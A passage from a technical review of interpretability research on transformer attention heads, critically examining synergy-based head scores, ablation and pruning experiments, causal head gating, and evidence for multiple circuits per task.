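A head could therefore rank as synergistic just because its activity is steady and unlike that of other heads. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compared the heads within each layer and found that those in middle layers were more distinct than those in early and late ones. If their activity is also predictable from one token to the next, a synergistic core could appear without any of these heads combining information.

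A simple control would pair one head's recording with another head's recording from a different prompt. This keeps each head's own pattern over time but removes any real interaction, so only synergy above this level would count as evidence of it. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones but do not report a control of this kind.

Noise can also change which type of information appears to dominate. *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems* (Liardi, Rosas and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two correlated sources contribute equally to a target. With little noise, the calculated synergy is 0.78 nats and the redundancy is 0.61 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). When the noise variance is 100 times larger, synergy falls to 0.02 and redundancy to 0.05. The system goes from mostly synergistic to mostly redundant, although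 the sources still combine in the same way. Early and late layers might therefore look redundant only because their activity is harder to predict. Dividing by the total information does not fix this, so the paper compares each score with those of random systems that have the same total information.

### The case for a common standard

Riedl and Rosas argue that information decomposition should be the standard for claims about synergy and emergence in AI. Their reason is that researchers use "synergy" for different things, from interactions between heads to gains from teamwork between agents, and so cannot compare their results. Under their proposal, a system is emergent only if its parts jointly carry information about task-relevant outcomes that no part carries alone.

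Riedl and Rosas use the synergistic-core study as one of their main examples. (Rosas is an author of both papers.) They cite its ablation results and consider the core causally necessary for abilities that require combining information. But the study measures the synergy two heads have about their own future activity, not about task-relevant outcomes. This satisfies only a weaker screening test, which Riedl and Rosas also describe, for whether a system could have emergent properties at all.

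Their practical guidelines are more cautious than their summary of the study. They warn that pairwise rankings cannot detect higher-order interactions and need both a null model and ablation. They also warn that synergy in observed activity is not the same as synergy under intervention, and that mutual information estimates from small samples tend to be too high. Synergy is what remains after subtracting several such estimates, so the errors accumulate. These are good reasons to use activity scores to choose which heads to ablate, and the ablation results to determine which ones are drivers.

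Riedl and Rosas also suggest that writing out a chain of thought spreads the work of combining information over many tokens, so each pass through the model combines less. They predict that a model trained to reason will therefore have lower synergy scores per pass than its base model. Testing this would require the control for unrelated heads, since the reasoning model's activity might also be more or less predictable from token to token than the base model's.

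### Entropy of attended positions

Bouchaffra records each head's activity differently, treating the sequence of positions the head attends to most in a GSM8K problem as a single symbol. The sample size of 500 problems is enough to explain why nearly every pair of heads in BERT's first layer scores 6.215.

If a head produces a different symbol for every problem, each symbol has an estimated probability of 1/500. The estimated entropy is then

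$$H = -500 \times \frac{1}{500} \ln \frac{1}{500} = \ln 500 \approx 6.215$$

No sample of 500 can give a higher value. If each of two heads has 500 different symbols, their combinations are also all different, so the joint entropy has the same value. The pair score is the mutual information:

$$H_1 + H_2 - H_{12} = \ln 500 + \ln 500 - \ln 500 = \ln 500$$

Two lists of random serial numbers would also get this score, as long as neither list repeated a number. With 1,000 problems and no repeated symbols, the score would rise to 6.908. Bouchaffra interprets the uniform scores as high redundancy among BERT's heads, but they need not reflect any relationship between the heads. If a head repeats four of its symbols once each, its entropy falls by about 0.011, which is enough to explain the few pairs that score 6.204.

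The same ceiling explains the negative scores for triples if the energy of a group of heads is −*H*, where *H* is the group's entropy. The main text instead sets the energy to *H*. By the dividend formula, that would give pairs negative scores and these triples positive ones, the opposite of what the paper reports. The appendix derives −*H* but drops the minus sign in the next line.

With an energy of −*H*, the dividend of heads 0, 1 and 2 is

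$$\Delta = -(H_0 + H_1 + H_2) + (H_{01} + H_{02} + H_{12}) - H_{012}$$

In GPT-2's first layer, head 1 has a lower entropy than the other heads. Call its entropy $h_1$, and suppose that every other entropy, single or joint, is at the ceiling $L = \ln 500$. Then the dividend for a triple that includes head 1 is $-(2L + h_1) + 3L - L = -h_1$, and the score for head 1 paired with either of the others is $L + h_1 - L = h_1$. The paper reports −5.403 for this triple and about 5.4 for the lowest pairs, which matches this calculation. The triple score therefore seems to be only head 1's entropy with a minus sign. Three heads at the ceiling would score −6.215 whether or not they were related. Bouchaffra correctly reads a negative triple score as a sign of redundancy under this sign convention, but the estimate would be negative even if there were no redundancy.

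Bouchaffra also used the scores to prune GPT-2. Each head's importance was its own entropy plus half the sum of its pair scores, and the heads with the lowest importance in each layer were removed. The table gives the model's perplexity on GSM8K, which is lower when the model predicts the text better:

| Heads removed | Lowest-scoring heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| 5% | 30.1 | – |
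| 10% | 31.6 | – |
| 20% | 33.4 | about 38 |

The method beat random pruning at 20%, but random pruning sometimes did better when 12% or less of the heads were removed. (The percentages are loose. At "5%" the method removed one of the twelve heads in each layer, which is 8%.)

The advantage at 20% is not evidence that the interaction scores help. If joint entropies are at the ceiling, the pair score for heads *i* and *j* is $H_i + H_j - L$. In a twelve-head layer, the importance calculated from a head's eleven pair scores is then $6H_i$ plus a constant shared by every head in the layer. The method therefore ranks heads by their own entropy alone and removes those whose attention varies least from problem to problem. That may be a sensible way to prune, since a head that always attends to the same positions probably responds little to the question. Perplexity is also a weak test of reasoning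 in a model this small. GPT-2 small got 0% on Huang's arithmetic problems, so it can predict the wording of a mathematics problem fairly well without being able to do the arithmetic.

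## Do heads that combine information carry multi-step mathematics?

*Spontaneous Functional Differentiation in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), later revised as *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, most directly connects this kind of synergy with multi-step reasoning. Zhang and colleagues scored heads while models solved GSM8K problems, then removed heads in order of score and counted how many problems the models still solved. Removing the most synergistic heads reduced that number more than removing the most redundant ones. They conclude that reasoning depends more on the synergistic heads, but their experiments don't rule out the simpler explanation that models depend heavily on their middle layers.

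### The composition and preservation scores

For a pair of heads, the composition score is the persistent synergy from the previous section, and the preservation score is the persistent redundancy. Averaging over a head's partners and subtracting gives its orientation:

$$S_{\text{orient}}(h) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq h}\left[S_{\text{comp}}(h,j) - S_{\text{pres}}(h,j)\right]$$

Here *N* is the number of heads. A head with a positive result is composition-oriented, and one with a negative result is preservation-oriented. (Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues subtract ranks instead. Subtracting the scores themselves gives more influence to whichever score varies more between heads.)

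The scores come from only ten GSM8K problems. The model writes up to 2,048 tokens for each, and at every token Zhang and colleagues record the length of each head's output vector. They put all the series on the same scale and use a Gaussian estimator, which captures only linear correlations.

Unrelated heads can look synergistic here too. If two unrelated heads each have activity that correlates at 0.5 with its own value one token later, this estimator gives the pair a composition score of 0.29 nats and a preservation score of zero. If the correlation is 0.9, the composition score is 1.66 nats.

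In Qwen3-8B-Base, the main model, preservation-oriented heads dominate layers 0–10 and 24–34, and composition-oriented heads dominate layers 11–23. Zhang and colleagues infer that the early layers pass information in, the middle layers recombine it and the late layers prepare the output.

They also scored whole layers, using the length of the MLP's output alone and then the length of the attention and MLP outputs added together. The other four models show how much the location of composition varies:

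| Model | Heads | MLPs alone | Attention and MLPs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Early to middle layers | Gradual rise after the early layers | Concentrated in the middle |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | Broad early-to-middle band | Spread over many inner layers | Inner and outer layers more distinct |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Alternates with preservation | Uneven | Uneven, but stronger in the middle |
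| Gemma3-12B | Broad and noisy | Fluctuates | Fluctuates, with a visible inner region |

Including attention usually sharpens the pattern. Zhang and colleagues suggest that attention selects information and the MLPs transform it. That is plausible, but the length of a sum of two vectors also depends on the angle between them, so a change in that angle could sharpen the pattern too. If the MLPs do much of the combining, a map of heads alone leaves out part of the mechanism.

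Zhang and colleagues interpret all five models as having an interior stage of composition. This is a weak prediction, since nearly all of a model's layers are interior. Scores that don't measure synergy can also peak in the middle layers. In the 22-layer TinyLlama, Bouchaffra found the most important heads in layers 8–16, using a score that mostly reflects how much a head's attention varies between problems.

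### Abstract rules in the middle layers

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the middle layers represent anything abstract by building word sequences that follow patterns such as ABBA. They used two vocabularies with no words in common, so the same pattern could appear as "cat dog dog cat" or "oil pig pig oil".

They first compared the two vocabularies with centred kernel alignment, which is high when sequences with similar activations in one vocabulary have counterparts with similar activations in the other. Alignment was higher in inner layers. Shared words can't explain this, but sequence length might. Three of the six patterns (ABA, ABB and AAB) have three words and the other three have four, so a layer that represented only length would still produce some alignment.

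The next test used only four-word patterns. Each sequence contained two complete examples of a pattern, followed by the first three words of another. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe to identify the pattern from what a layer added to the residual stream, using sequences in one vocabulary, then tested it on sequences in the other. The probe did better in inner layers. The accuracy of a second probe, trained to identify the last visible word, varied differently across layers. They take this as evidence that the inner layers carry information about the pattern more than about the words.

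This test also has a shortcut. The six patterns are AABA, AABB, ABAA, ABAB, ABBA and ABBB, so the first three words of a pattern leave only two possibilities. A probe could therefore reach 50% accuracy without any information from the two complete examples, compared with 17% for random guessing. A peak below 50% would show only that a layer detects repeated words, which the duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 small also do. Accuracy above 50% would be better evidence that the layer represents the rule.

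Another analysis used real reasoning text, the first 30 tokens of answers to 50 GSM8K problems. Activations in the inner layers varied along fewer independent directions, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as compression into a more abstract form. Like the rule tests, this analysis covers whole layers, so it doesn't show that the composition-oriented heads supply the abstract information.

### Removing whole layers

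Zhang and colleagues then tested how much later layers depend on each layer. In four experiments, they removed a layer's contribution and measured the relative change in what a later layer added to the residual stream:

- They skipped the layer throughout the run.
- They skipped it only while the model processed the prompt, and restored it when the model began writing.
- They left the original run unchanged, subtracted the layer's contribution from the input to one later layer, and recomputed only that later layer.
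- They made the same subtraction but measured the change only at later positions in the text.

Inner layers generally had larger effects than the outermost ones. The sensitive band was narrow in Qwen3-4B, wider in Qwen3-14B and patchier in Gemma.

The prompt-only experiment is the most useful of the four. Later computation changed even though the missing layer had been restored, so it depends on information that the layer normally writes while the model processes the question. That information could be an intermediate result, but it could also be the numbers in the problem or the format of the prompt.

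The last experiment is meant to isolate information that the model reuses later. But as Zhang and colleagues describe it, they subtract the layer's contribution at every position, including the later ones where they measure the change. Some of the change could therefore come from removing what the layer wrote at those later positions. Subtracting only the contributions at earlier positions would avoid this.

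Another problem is that the interventions differ in size. Zhang and colleagues report that middle layers change the residual stream more than outer layers do, so removing a middle layer causes a larger disturbance. Replacing each layer's contribution with a random vector of the same length would help show how much the content of that contribution matters.

A layer can also be influential without combining the results of separate steps. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) found that skipping layers in the first half of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models affected later computation and the output much more than skipping layers in the second half. But it found no evidence that the models used greater depth to combine intermediate results on questions that require several linked facts.

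### Removing heads in order

In the main causal test, Zhang and colleagues measured GSM8K accuracy as they removed more and more heads. They excluded the first and last layers, ranked the remaining heads by orientation, and zeroed their weights in three orders: composition-oriented first, preservation-oriented first, and random.

The models were Gemma3-12B-IT, Llama-3.1-8B and the 4-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base models. Removing composition-oriented heads first consistently did more damage than removing preservation-oriented heads first, and typically more than removing heads at random.

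Zhang and colleagues plot these results as curves and don't give accuracies for particular numbers of heads. The first version of the paper describes a performance loss of "up to 400 percent", which can't refer to accuracy, because accuracy can't fall by more than 100%.

One or two heads could strongly affect how accuracy changes as heads are removed. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, removed heads from four Qwen-based models, starting with those that mattered least to the reasoning text. GSM8K accuracy stayed near normal at first and then fell sharply. It had halved after the removal of 40 or 44 of the 336 heads in the two smaller models, and 118 of the 784 heads in the two larger ones.

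In a preliminary test, Mishra also removed one head that had scored as extremely important. Accuracy fell from 60.4% to 2.6% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 68.8% to 1.4% in a 7-billion-parameter one. In the larger model, removing one of three randomly chosen early-layer heads lowered accuracy by 45.4 points. Mishra draws no conclusion from such a small sample, but the results suggest a problem for cumulative ablation. Ablating in random order removes any particular head halfway through on average, while ablating in ranked order might remove it almost immediately. One crucial head could then account for much of the gap between the curves. Repeating the cumulative ablation with such heads always left in place would show whether the other composition-oriented heads matter as a group.

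### Are the heads important, or just their layers?

Layer depth could explain this result, as it could in the synergistic-core experiments, because Zhang and colleagues did not match the random heads to the composition-oriented heads by layer. Composition-oriented heads are mostly in inner layers, and the layer experiments indicate that later computation depends more on those layers.

Excluding the first and last layers only partly addresses this. *Thought Anchors* (2025), a study of reasoning text in a 14-billion-parameter model, used a stricter control. For each selected head it removed, the control removed a random head from the same layer, except in layers where most heads were selected. Huang used 1,000 control draws in GPT-2 small and found that removing five selected heads did more damage than removing random heads or heads from matching layers, so a good ranking can pass a layer-matched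 control.

Llama-3.1-8B is probably the most informative of the five models because its composition- and preservation-oriented heads alternate across the intermediate layers instead of forming one block. Depth should therefore explain less of the difference between the removal orders, though it could still explain some of it because some layers are more important to the model than others.

### Is the damage specific to reasoning?

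Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy only on GSM8K, so they don't show whether removing the same heads would also harm tasks that require little reasoning. This matters because a model that can no longer write coherent text will also fail at mathematics.

Damage can be more selective. Bair and colleagues removed five heads from Llama-3.1-8B, which cut GSM8K performance by 40.6% but performance on general tasks by only about 1%. With mean ablation instead of zero ablation, the drops were 36.3% and 1%. Removing five random heads cut GSM8K performance by about 6%. A similar contrast for composition-oriented heads would be much stronger evidence that they carry multi-step mathematics than a low GSM8K score alone.

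Even that contrast might not be specific to reasoning. Mishra measured each head's effect on reasoning text and subtracted its effect on matched text without reasoning. The new ranking differed from the original about as much as the new rankings from two halves of the data differed from each other, so the subtraction did not reveal a separate set of reasoning heads. Heads that handle numbers or mathematical language in general could explain both results, because they would matter more for GSM8K than for general tasks without being specific to its reasoning steps.

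The first version of Zhang and colleagues' paper compares the Easy and Challenge sections of the ARC science exam. In a drawing of the network of heads, the two types of head were mixed together for the Easy section and separate for the Challenge section. This comparison is based on recorded activity, not ablation. The revised version uses network drawings only as additional evidence because they depend on how the network is built and displayed.

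### No intermediate step was measured

The ablations score only the final number, so they cannot match any head with the step it affects.

To find the heads behind one step, experimenters could give the model a correct solution up to that step and measure the probability of the step's result as they remove heads. Measuring the probability of the final answer after a full written solution would not help much. Mishra found that this probability is nearly one in intact models, because the solution has usually stated the answer already. In the two smaller models, choosing which heads to keep by their effect on the reasoning text preserved 27.6 and 32.2 percentage points more accuracy than choosing them by their effect on the final answer.

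Zhang and colleagues also don't test whether high-scoring pairs interact causally. Comparing single and joint drops, both for high-scoring pairs and for low-scoring pairs from the same layers, would test whether the score predicts interactions.

### What a clear answer would imply

The composition score would pass a fair test if removing high-scoring heads damaged a chosen step more than removing other heads from the same layers did, without damaging other tasks as much. Researchers could then record activity on a few problems to get a useful shortlist of heads that may drive the step. They could focus compute-intensive ablation searches on those heads and look among the preservation-oriented heads for ones that don't affect the step.

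Passing would still not show that the heads perform the step. Quirke (2026), in *Ablation-Reversible Heads Don't Transfer*, studied heads that were necessary for a behaviour, encoded it in a form a linear probe could read, and restored it when put back after ablation. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, copying these heads' activations into another prompt routinely failed to transfer the computation. Composition-oriented heads would also need to pass this kind of transfer test.

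If the difference disappeared after matching by layer, the composition score would be little more than an indirect way to find a model's influential layers, and researchers would need another way to choose which combinations of heads to ablate. Heads could still combine information during reasoning, because the length of a head's output might not capture the relevant content.

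## Is a head's role fixed, or does it depend on which other heads are active?

Cumulative ablation removes heads in a chosen order. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) instead use an optimiser to turn all the heads up or down jointly. They repeated the fit with ten random seeds, and the same head often helped in one fit and made no difference in another. They conclude that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. This is probably true of many heads, but for mathematics, random error in the fits could explain most of the variation.

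### One gate per head

Each head gets a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. At 1 the head works normally, and at 0 it contributes nothing. The model's own weights stay frozen, so Llama-3.1-8B has only 1,024 numbers to fit, which takes minutes. The procedure is:

1. Collect prompts and the texts that the model should produce. These can be full written solutions.
2. Adjust all the gates together to make those texts more probable.
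3. Starting from these gates, continue fitting with a small push towards 1 on every gate. Call the results $G^+$.
4. Go back to the gates from step 2 and continue with a small push towards 0 instead. Call the results $G^-$.

In each step, the optimiser minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) - \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

where *x* is a prompt, *y* is its target text, and $\sigma^{-1}$ is the inverse sigmoid, which rises with the gate. The weight λ is zero in step 2, positive in step 3 and negative in step 4.

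The pushes are there for heads that make no difference. After step 2, such a head's gate could be near 1 by accident, which would look like importance. With the pushes, it moves to 1 in one fit and to 0 in the other, while the gates of heads that matter stay roughly where they are. These made-up gate values show how the scores work:

| $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Facilitating ($G^-$) | Interfering ($1 - G^+$) | Irrelevant ($G^+ \times (1 - G^-)$) |
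|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.95 | **0.95** | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | **0.95** | 0.05 |
| 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 | **0.93** |

A head could also have a low $G^+$ and a high $G^-$, which would make it both interfering and facilitating. It would hurt when most other heads are on and help when many are off. Nam and colleagues seem to mean this pattern when they say the two gates occasionally diverge, perhaps because of richer interactions.

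### What a joint fit can detect

In the earlier example, a reader *r* needs a message from either *a* or its backup *b*, and *c* does nothing. With gates between 0 and 1, the score becomes $v = r(a + b - ab)$. Raising *a*'s gate increases the score at the rate $r(1-b)$, so *a*'s gate has no effect when *b* is fully on.

The push towards 0 lowers both suppliers' gates, so each begins to matter. If *b*'s gate falls slightly faster, *a* matters more and *b* matters less. The fit then keeps *a* and drops *b*, labelling *r* and *a* as facilitating and *b* and *c* as irrelevant. With another seed, it might keep *b* instead of *a*.

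The fit adjusts each gate while the others are changing too, so it finds a supplier that single removals would miss. But it returns only one number per head, so it doesn't show that *r* depends on *a* or that *b* could replace *a*. A single fit also can't distinguish the backup, *b*, from *c*, which does nothing. Several fits might, because *r* should appear in all of them, *a* and *b* in some, and *c* in none.

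### How many heads mathematics needs

Nam and colleagues fitted gates for Llama-3.1-8B and three Llama 3.2 models with 1 or 3 billion parameters. They used written mathematics solutions, common-sense questions and syntax tasks, and counted a label when its score was at least 0.5. The first two columns of results cover all four models, and the last two cover the ten seeds for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Task | Facilitating | Irrelevant | Facilitating in every fit | Facilitating in at least one fit |
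|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 52.6% | 39.0% | 25.3% | 75.0% |
| Common sense | 27.4% | 64.6% | 18.7% | 60.3% |
| Syntax | 25.6% | 63.0% | 1.4% | 68.5% |

Nam and colleagues suggest that mathematics uses more heads because it is more complex and takes several steps. The length of the target text could also matter. As written, the objective sums the log-probabilities of all the target tokens, so a fixed push towards 0 is weaker relative to the task when the target is a long solution rather than a short answer. More heads would then remain for mathematics even if no single step needed more of them.

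The variety of the problems may be another reason. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that differently worded prompts for the same grammatical task activated different circuits in GPT-2 small, and that the circuits for two groups of wordings had almost no overlap. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual methods average over a dataset and return one circuit, even if the model handles some examples differently. One set of gates for all of mathematics has the same limitation. The 52.6% could combine several smaller groups of heads, each needed for a different kind of problem.

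### Irrelevant in one fit, needed in another

Across all the tasks, 84.0% of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one fit. An "irrelevant" label from a single fit is therefore weak evidence that a head plays no role. It means only that the model doesn't need the head when the other gates have their fitted values.

Research on explaining classifiers has terms for this distinction. Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, ask whether an input feature appears in some sufficient explanation (relevancy) or in all of them (necessity). In the example above, *r* is necessary, *a* and *b* are relevant but not necessary, and *c* is neither. Only *c* is a bystander. (An interfering head is not a bystander either, although no minimal set of heads that does the task would include it.)

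A toy circuit from Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, shows how far relevance and necessity can come apart. Six components feed an XOR, and the correct output is the input bit $x_2$:

- Component 1 outputs $x_2$.
- Components 2 and 3 both output $x_1$.
- Components 4 and 5 both output $x_1 \oplus x_2$.
- Component 6 always outputs 0.

Component 1 is sufficient alone, and components 2 and 4 are sufficient together because the two copies of $x_1$ cancel. Each of the first five components belongs to some but not all of the minimal sufficient sets, and component 6 belongs to none.

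The same example shows why trimming a sufficient set one component at a time can stop too early. Components 1, 2 and 3 together give the right output, and so does component 1 alone, but removing any single component from the full set makes the output wrong.

### Checking the labels

Nam and colleagues tested the labels by starting from the $G^+$ gates and switching heads off in order of score. Switching off facilitating heads made the target text less probable, switching off interfering heads made it more probable, and switching off irrelevant heads changed little. This shows that the labels describe the fitted state well. Some irrelevant heads could still be backups, because $G^+$ leaves most heads on, including the ones they would back up.

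They also compared the labels with activation patching in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using six simple word tasks, such as giving antonyms, and a set of abstract pattern tasks for which earlier work had found symbol-abstraction, induction and retrieval heads. The heads identified through patching had much higher facilitation scores than other heads (*p* < 10⁻⁸ for the word tasks and *p* < 10⁻¹⁵ for the pattern tasks).

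The comparison used each head's highest score over 10 or 20 fits. This makes sense if several sets of heads are sufficient, but it also makes a high score easy to reach. On the three main datasets, about 70% of this model's heads were facilitating in at least one of ten fits. The result suggests that gating rarely misses a head that patching finds. It does not suggest that most facilitating heads would pass a patching test. Nam and colleagues describe gating as more sensitive than precise.

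### Could the variation be noise?

Small labelling errors add up over ten fits. If each fit wrongly labelled a true bystander as facilitating 5% of the time, 40% of true bystanders would be labelled facilitating in at least one fit.

Noise alone could produce the mathematics figures. Suppose that half of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B always facilitate mathematics, the other half never do, and each fit mislabels 6.6% of heads at random. Ten fits would then label 25.3% of heads as facilitating every time and 74.7% at least once, almost exactly what Nam and colleagues found. A typical fit would label 50% as facilitating, also close to the 52.6% they observed. So the mathematics results could arise even if there were only one sufficient set of heads.

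The syntax results are harder to explain this way. To match them, each fit would have to miss about a quarter of the heads the task needs, which should make it do the task badly. If the fits do the task well, the missing heads were more likely replaceable.

Studies that compare other methods across seeds or samples give some support to the noise explanation:

- *MechSparse* (2026) scored heads and MLPs twice with different seeds. The scores had a correlation of 0.999, yet the two sets of selected heads had an overlap of only 0.56 (the number of shared heads divided by the number in either set). The paper attributes this to near-ties at the cut-off.
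- *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an average overlap of 0.973 between seeds in image models, using a procedure designed for stability. Much of the variation between seeds is therefore avoidable, at least in those models.
- Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, resampled the data behind circuit searches and got an average overlap of 0.56. They say that this instability is consistent with several valid circuits but doesn't prove that there are several, since sampling error could cause some of it.

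The circuit found also depends on the search method. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, two search methods applied to the same task gave circuits with an overlap of 0.23, while one of those methods gave an overlap of 0.56 between circuits for different tasks.

A more direct test for gating would be to find a head that one fit keeps and another drops. If removing it from the first fit's heads hurts performance on the task, and the second fit's heads do the task equally well without it, then the head's role depends on which other heads are active.

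### Many working circuits for one task

Several valid circuits can exist in principle. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) exhaustively checked candidate circuits in toy networks and found several that reproduced the network's behaviour without error. The search didn't use an optimiser, so optimisation noise can't explain why it found more than one.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) repeatedly searched GPT-2 for circuits, small sets of connections that could do a task with every other connection set to zero, and penalised overlap with the circuits they had already found. (They are not the Chen and colleagues who studied AND and OR gates.) On the indirect-object task, two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 connections both chose the right name every time but shared only 96 connections. Only 11 connections were common to all 20 circuits in a set with an average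 accuracy of 99.6%.

Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that the differences between circuits can't be noise, because all the circuits work well. This is a fair argument for the two nearly separate circuits. The count of 11 connections shared by all 20 circuits is weaker evidence, because a connection that each search finds 80% of the time would appear in all 20 only about 1% of the time. Small shared cores also accounted for most of the performance. One 11-connection core, which they obtained by intersecting circuits, was over 90% accurate by itself.

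It is also unclear whether the intact model uses all of these circuits. GPT-2 small has more than 30,000 connections in this description, so a search could assemble a circuit that works but normally contributes little. Some of the variety also comes from using a loose criterion for what the circuit must reproduce. With another search method, the lowest overlap between runs on this task was 0.064 when the circuit only had to get the answer right, and 0.340 when it had to match the full model's probabilities for every token.

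The paper's clearest evidence of context dependence comes from ablating three connections in the full model. Removing any one left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two cut it to about 31%. This matches the majority function, in which any two of three are enough. The result is puzzling, though, because the three connections form one path, from the input through the first MLP and head 10.7 to the output, so removing two should have much the same effect as removing one.

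Different circuits can also carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models. Repeated searches returned circuits with different connections, but the circuits were interchangeable, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of their performance. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, reports alternative circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. Comparing lists of components is therefore not enough to tell whether a model has several ways of doing a task.

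### Several routes to an intermediate answer

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) comes closest of these studies to testing an intermediate reasoning step, but it is about MLP neurons rather than heads. Yavuz gave two-step questions to three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. One question, for example, requires going from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. For each chain of facts, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and copied their activations from the model's run on the first-step question, whose answer is Simba in this example, into its run on the full question. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer to the correct final one. Copying the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

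Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons, so the results don't depend on where a search happened to stop. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change the preference. This was much more common when the model had been less confident: 13 of 15 cases with a small margin for the right answer, against 4 of 13 with a large one. (Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results.)

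These subsets need not be separate mechanisms. The neurons' effects were mostly additive, and few pairs interacted noticeably. If 12 neurons each make "Simba" a little more likely, and "Scar" starts only slightly ahead, then either half of the group may be enough to change the model's answer to "Simba". Two sets of heads could each be sufficient for the same reason.

### Separating examples from instructions

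Ordinary gating covers everything a task requires. To give an antonym after ten worked examples, a model has to work out what the task is and then find the antonym, and a facilitating head could contribute to either. Nam and colleagues separate these with a contrastive version, which fits one set of gates to keep one form of a task and destroy another:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} = \mathcal{L}(\text{retain}) - \mathcal{L}(\text{forget})$$

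(As written, the two pushes on the gates cancel in this formula, so the actual fitting procedure may differ slightly.)

Each of the six word tasks came in two formats, one with ten examples and the other with a written instruction and a single example. The gates were fitted on five tasks and tested on the sixth. Gates fitted to destroy learning from examples reduced accuracy on the new task's ten-example format to zero, while accuracy on the instruction format usually stayed well above zero. The reverse fit gave a similar pattern.

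The separation was often incomplete. On the task of turning singular nouns into plurals, the gates meant to preserve learning from examples lowered accuracy with examples only from 98% to 92%, while accuracy with instructions fell from 98% to 0%. The gates meant to preserve instruction following did worse, cutting accuracy with instructions from 98% to 21%. Performance in the retained format held up on four of the six tasks for examples and three for instructions.

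*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) independently checked this by locating the heads that carry task information when a prompt gives instructions and when it gives examples. The two sets of heads were partly different. The heads found with instructions were more useful for examples than the heads found with examples were for instructions, which also suggests partial overlap.

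### Could gating isolate one reasoning step?

The contrastive method could be adapted to a single step. For an unwritten step, the three prompts from *Bridge Routing Heads* would suit it well. The gates would be fitted to remove the model's ability to get from Rod Laver to Australia while keeping its ability to get from Australia to Canberra. If the gates isolated the step, they should also stop the model from answering the full question about Laver, as well as full questions about chains of facts not used in the fit.

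For a written step, the "forget" part could cover only the tokens that state the step's result, and the "retain" part could cover the rest of the solution. Because the fit uses a fixed text, the correct result would stay in the context for later steps, and their probabilities would fall only if the gates damaged those steps too. Retaining the other numbers in the solution would help protect heads that only write numbers.

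Destroying a step also requires accounting for its backups. In the reader example, the fit has to turn off *r*, or both *a* and *b*. Hadad and colleagues call such groups blocking sets and prove a duality between them and sufficient circuits. But one fit needs to find only one blocking set. If it turns off *r*, it can leave *a* and *b* on, and they would look unimportant. Finding all the heads that drive a step would still take many fits, plus ablations to check which differences between the fits are real.

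## Which heads carry reasoning steps that are never written out?

Gating and ablation can show which heads a task needs, but not what those heads pass to each other, which is often the main question for an unwritten step. The measures so far test whether the effects of two heads are additive. Heads can also interact when one head's output becomes part of another's input.

### Altering one connection

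Path patching tests a single connection between two heads. Wang and colleagues used it to trace the indirect-object circuit. With a sending head *h*, a receiving head *r*, an original prompt *x* and an altered prompt *x′*, it works like this:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save every head's output.
2. Run it on *x* again with every head frozen at its original output, except *h*, which gets its output from *x′*. Record the query, key or value input that now reaches *r*.
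3. Run it on *x* once more with nothing frozen, but give *r* the recorded input. Measure how far the answer moves.

The residual stream is a sum, so if we ignore the MLPs, step 2 just swaps one term in what *r* reads:

$$\text{input}_r = \text{stream}_r(x) - h(x) + h(x')$$

In practice the MLPs do respond in step 2, so an effect that reaches *r* through an MLP still counts as direct. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes the usual procedure, which is to find the heads that most affect the output directly, then the heads that feed into those, and so on backwards.

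The two kinds of interaction often occur together, as when *r* can only use what *a* sends (the AND pattern). But two heads in the same layer can back each other up with no path between them. The four-run comparison also gives the same number whichever head is the sender. Path patching, like removing a single head, can miss a contribution that has a backup. If *a* and its backup *b* both send "Texas" to *r*, the experimenter has to alter both paths at once.

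Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) extended the method to sets of paths in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*. The experimenter lists the paths that should matter, feeds all the others a different input, and measures how much of the behaviour survives. The researchers used this to test the textbook account of induction heads in a two-layer model with no MLPs. In that account, an induction head's key comes from a previous-token head, and its query and value come straight from the tokens. These paths explained only 28.2% of the two induction heads' effect on the model's predictions. Adding paths through other first-layer heads raised this to 48.6%. So even when researchers know the main heads and have a sensible explanation of how they work, the explanation can miss half of what passes between them.

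### A logic problem in four stages

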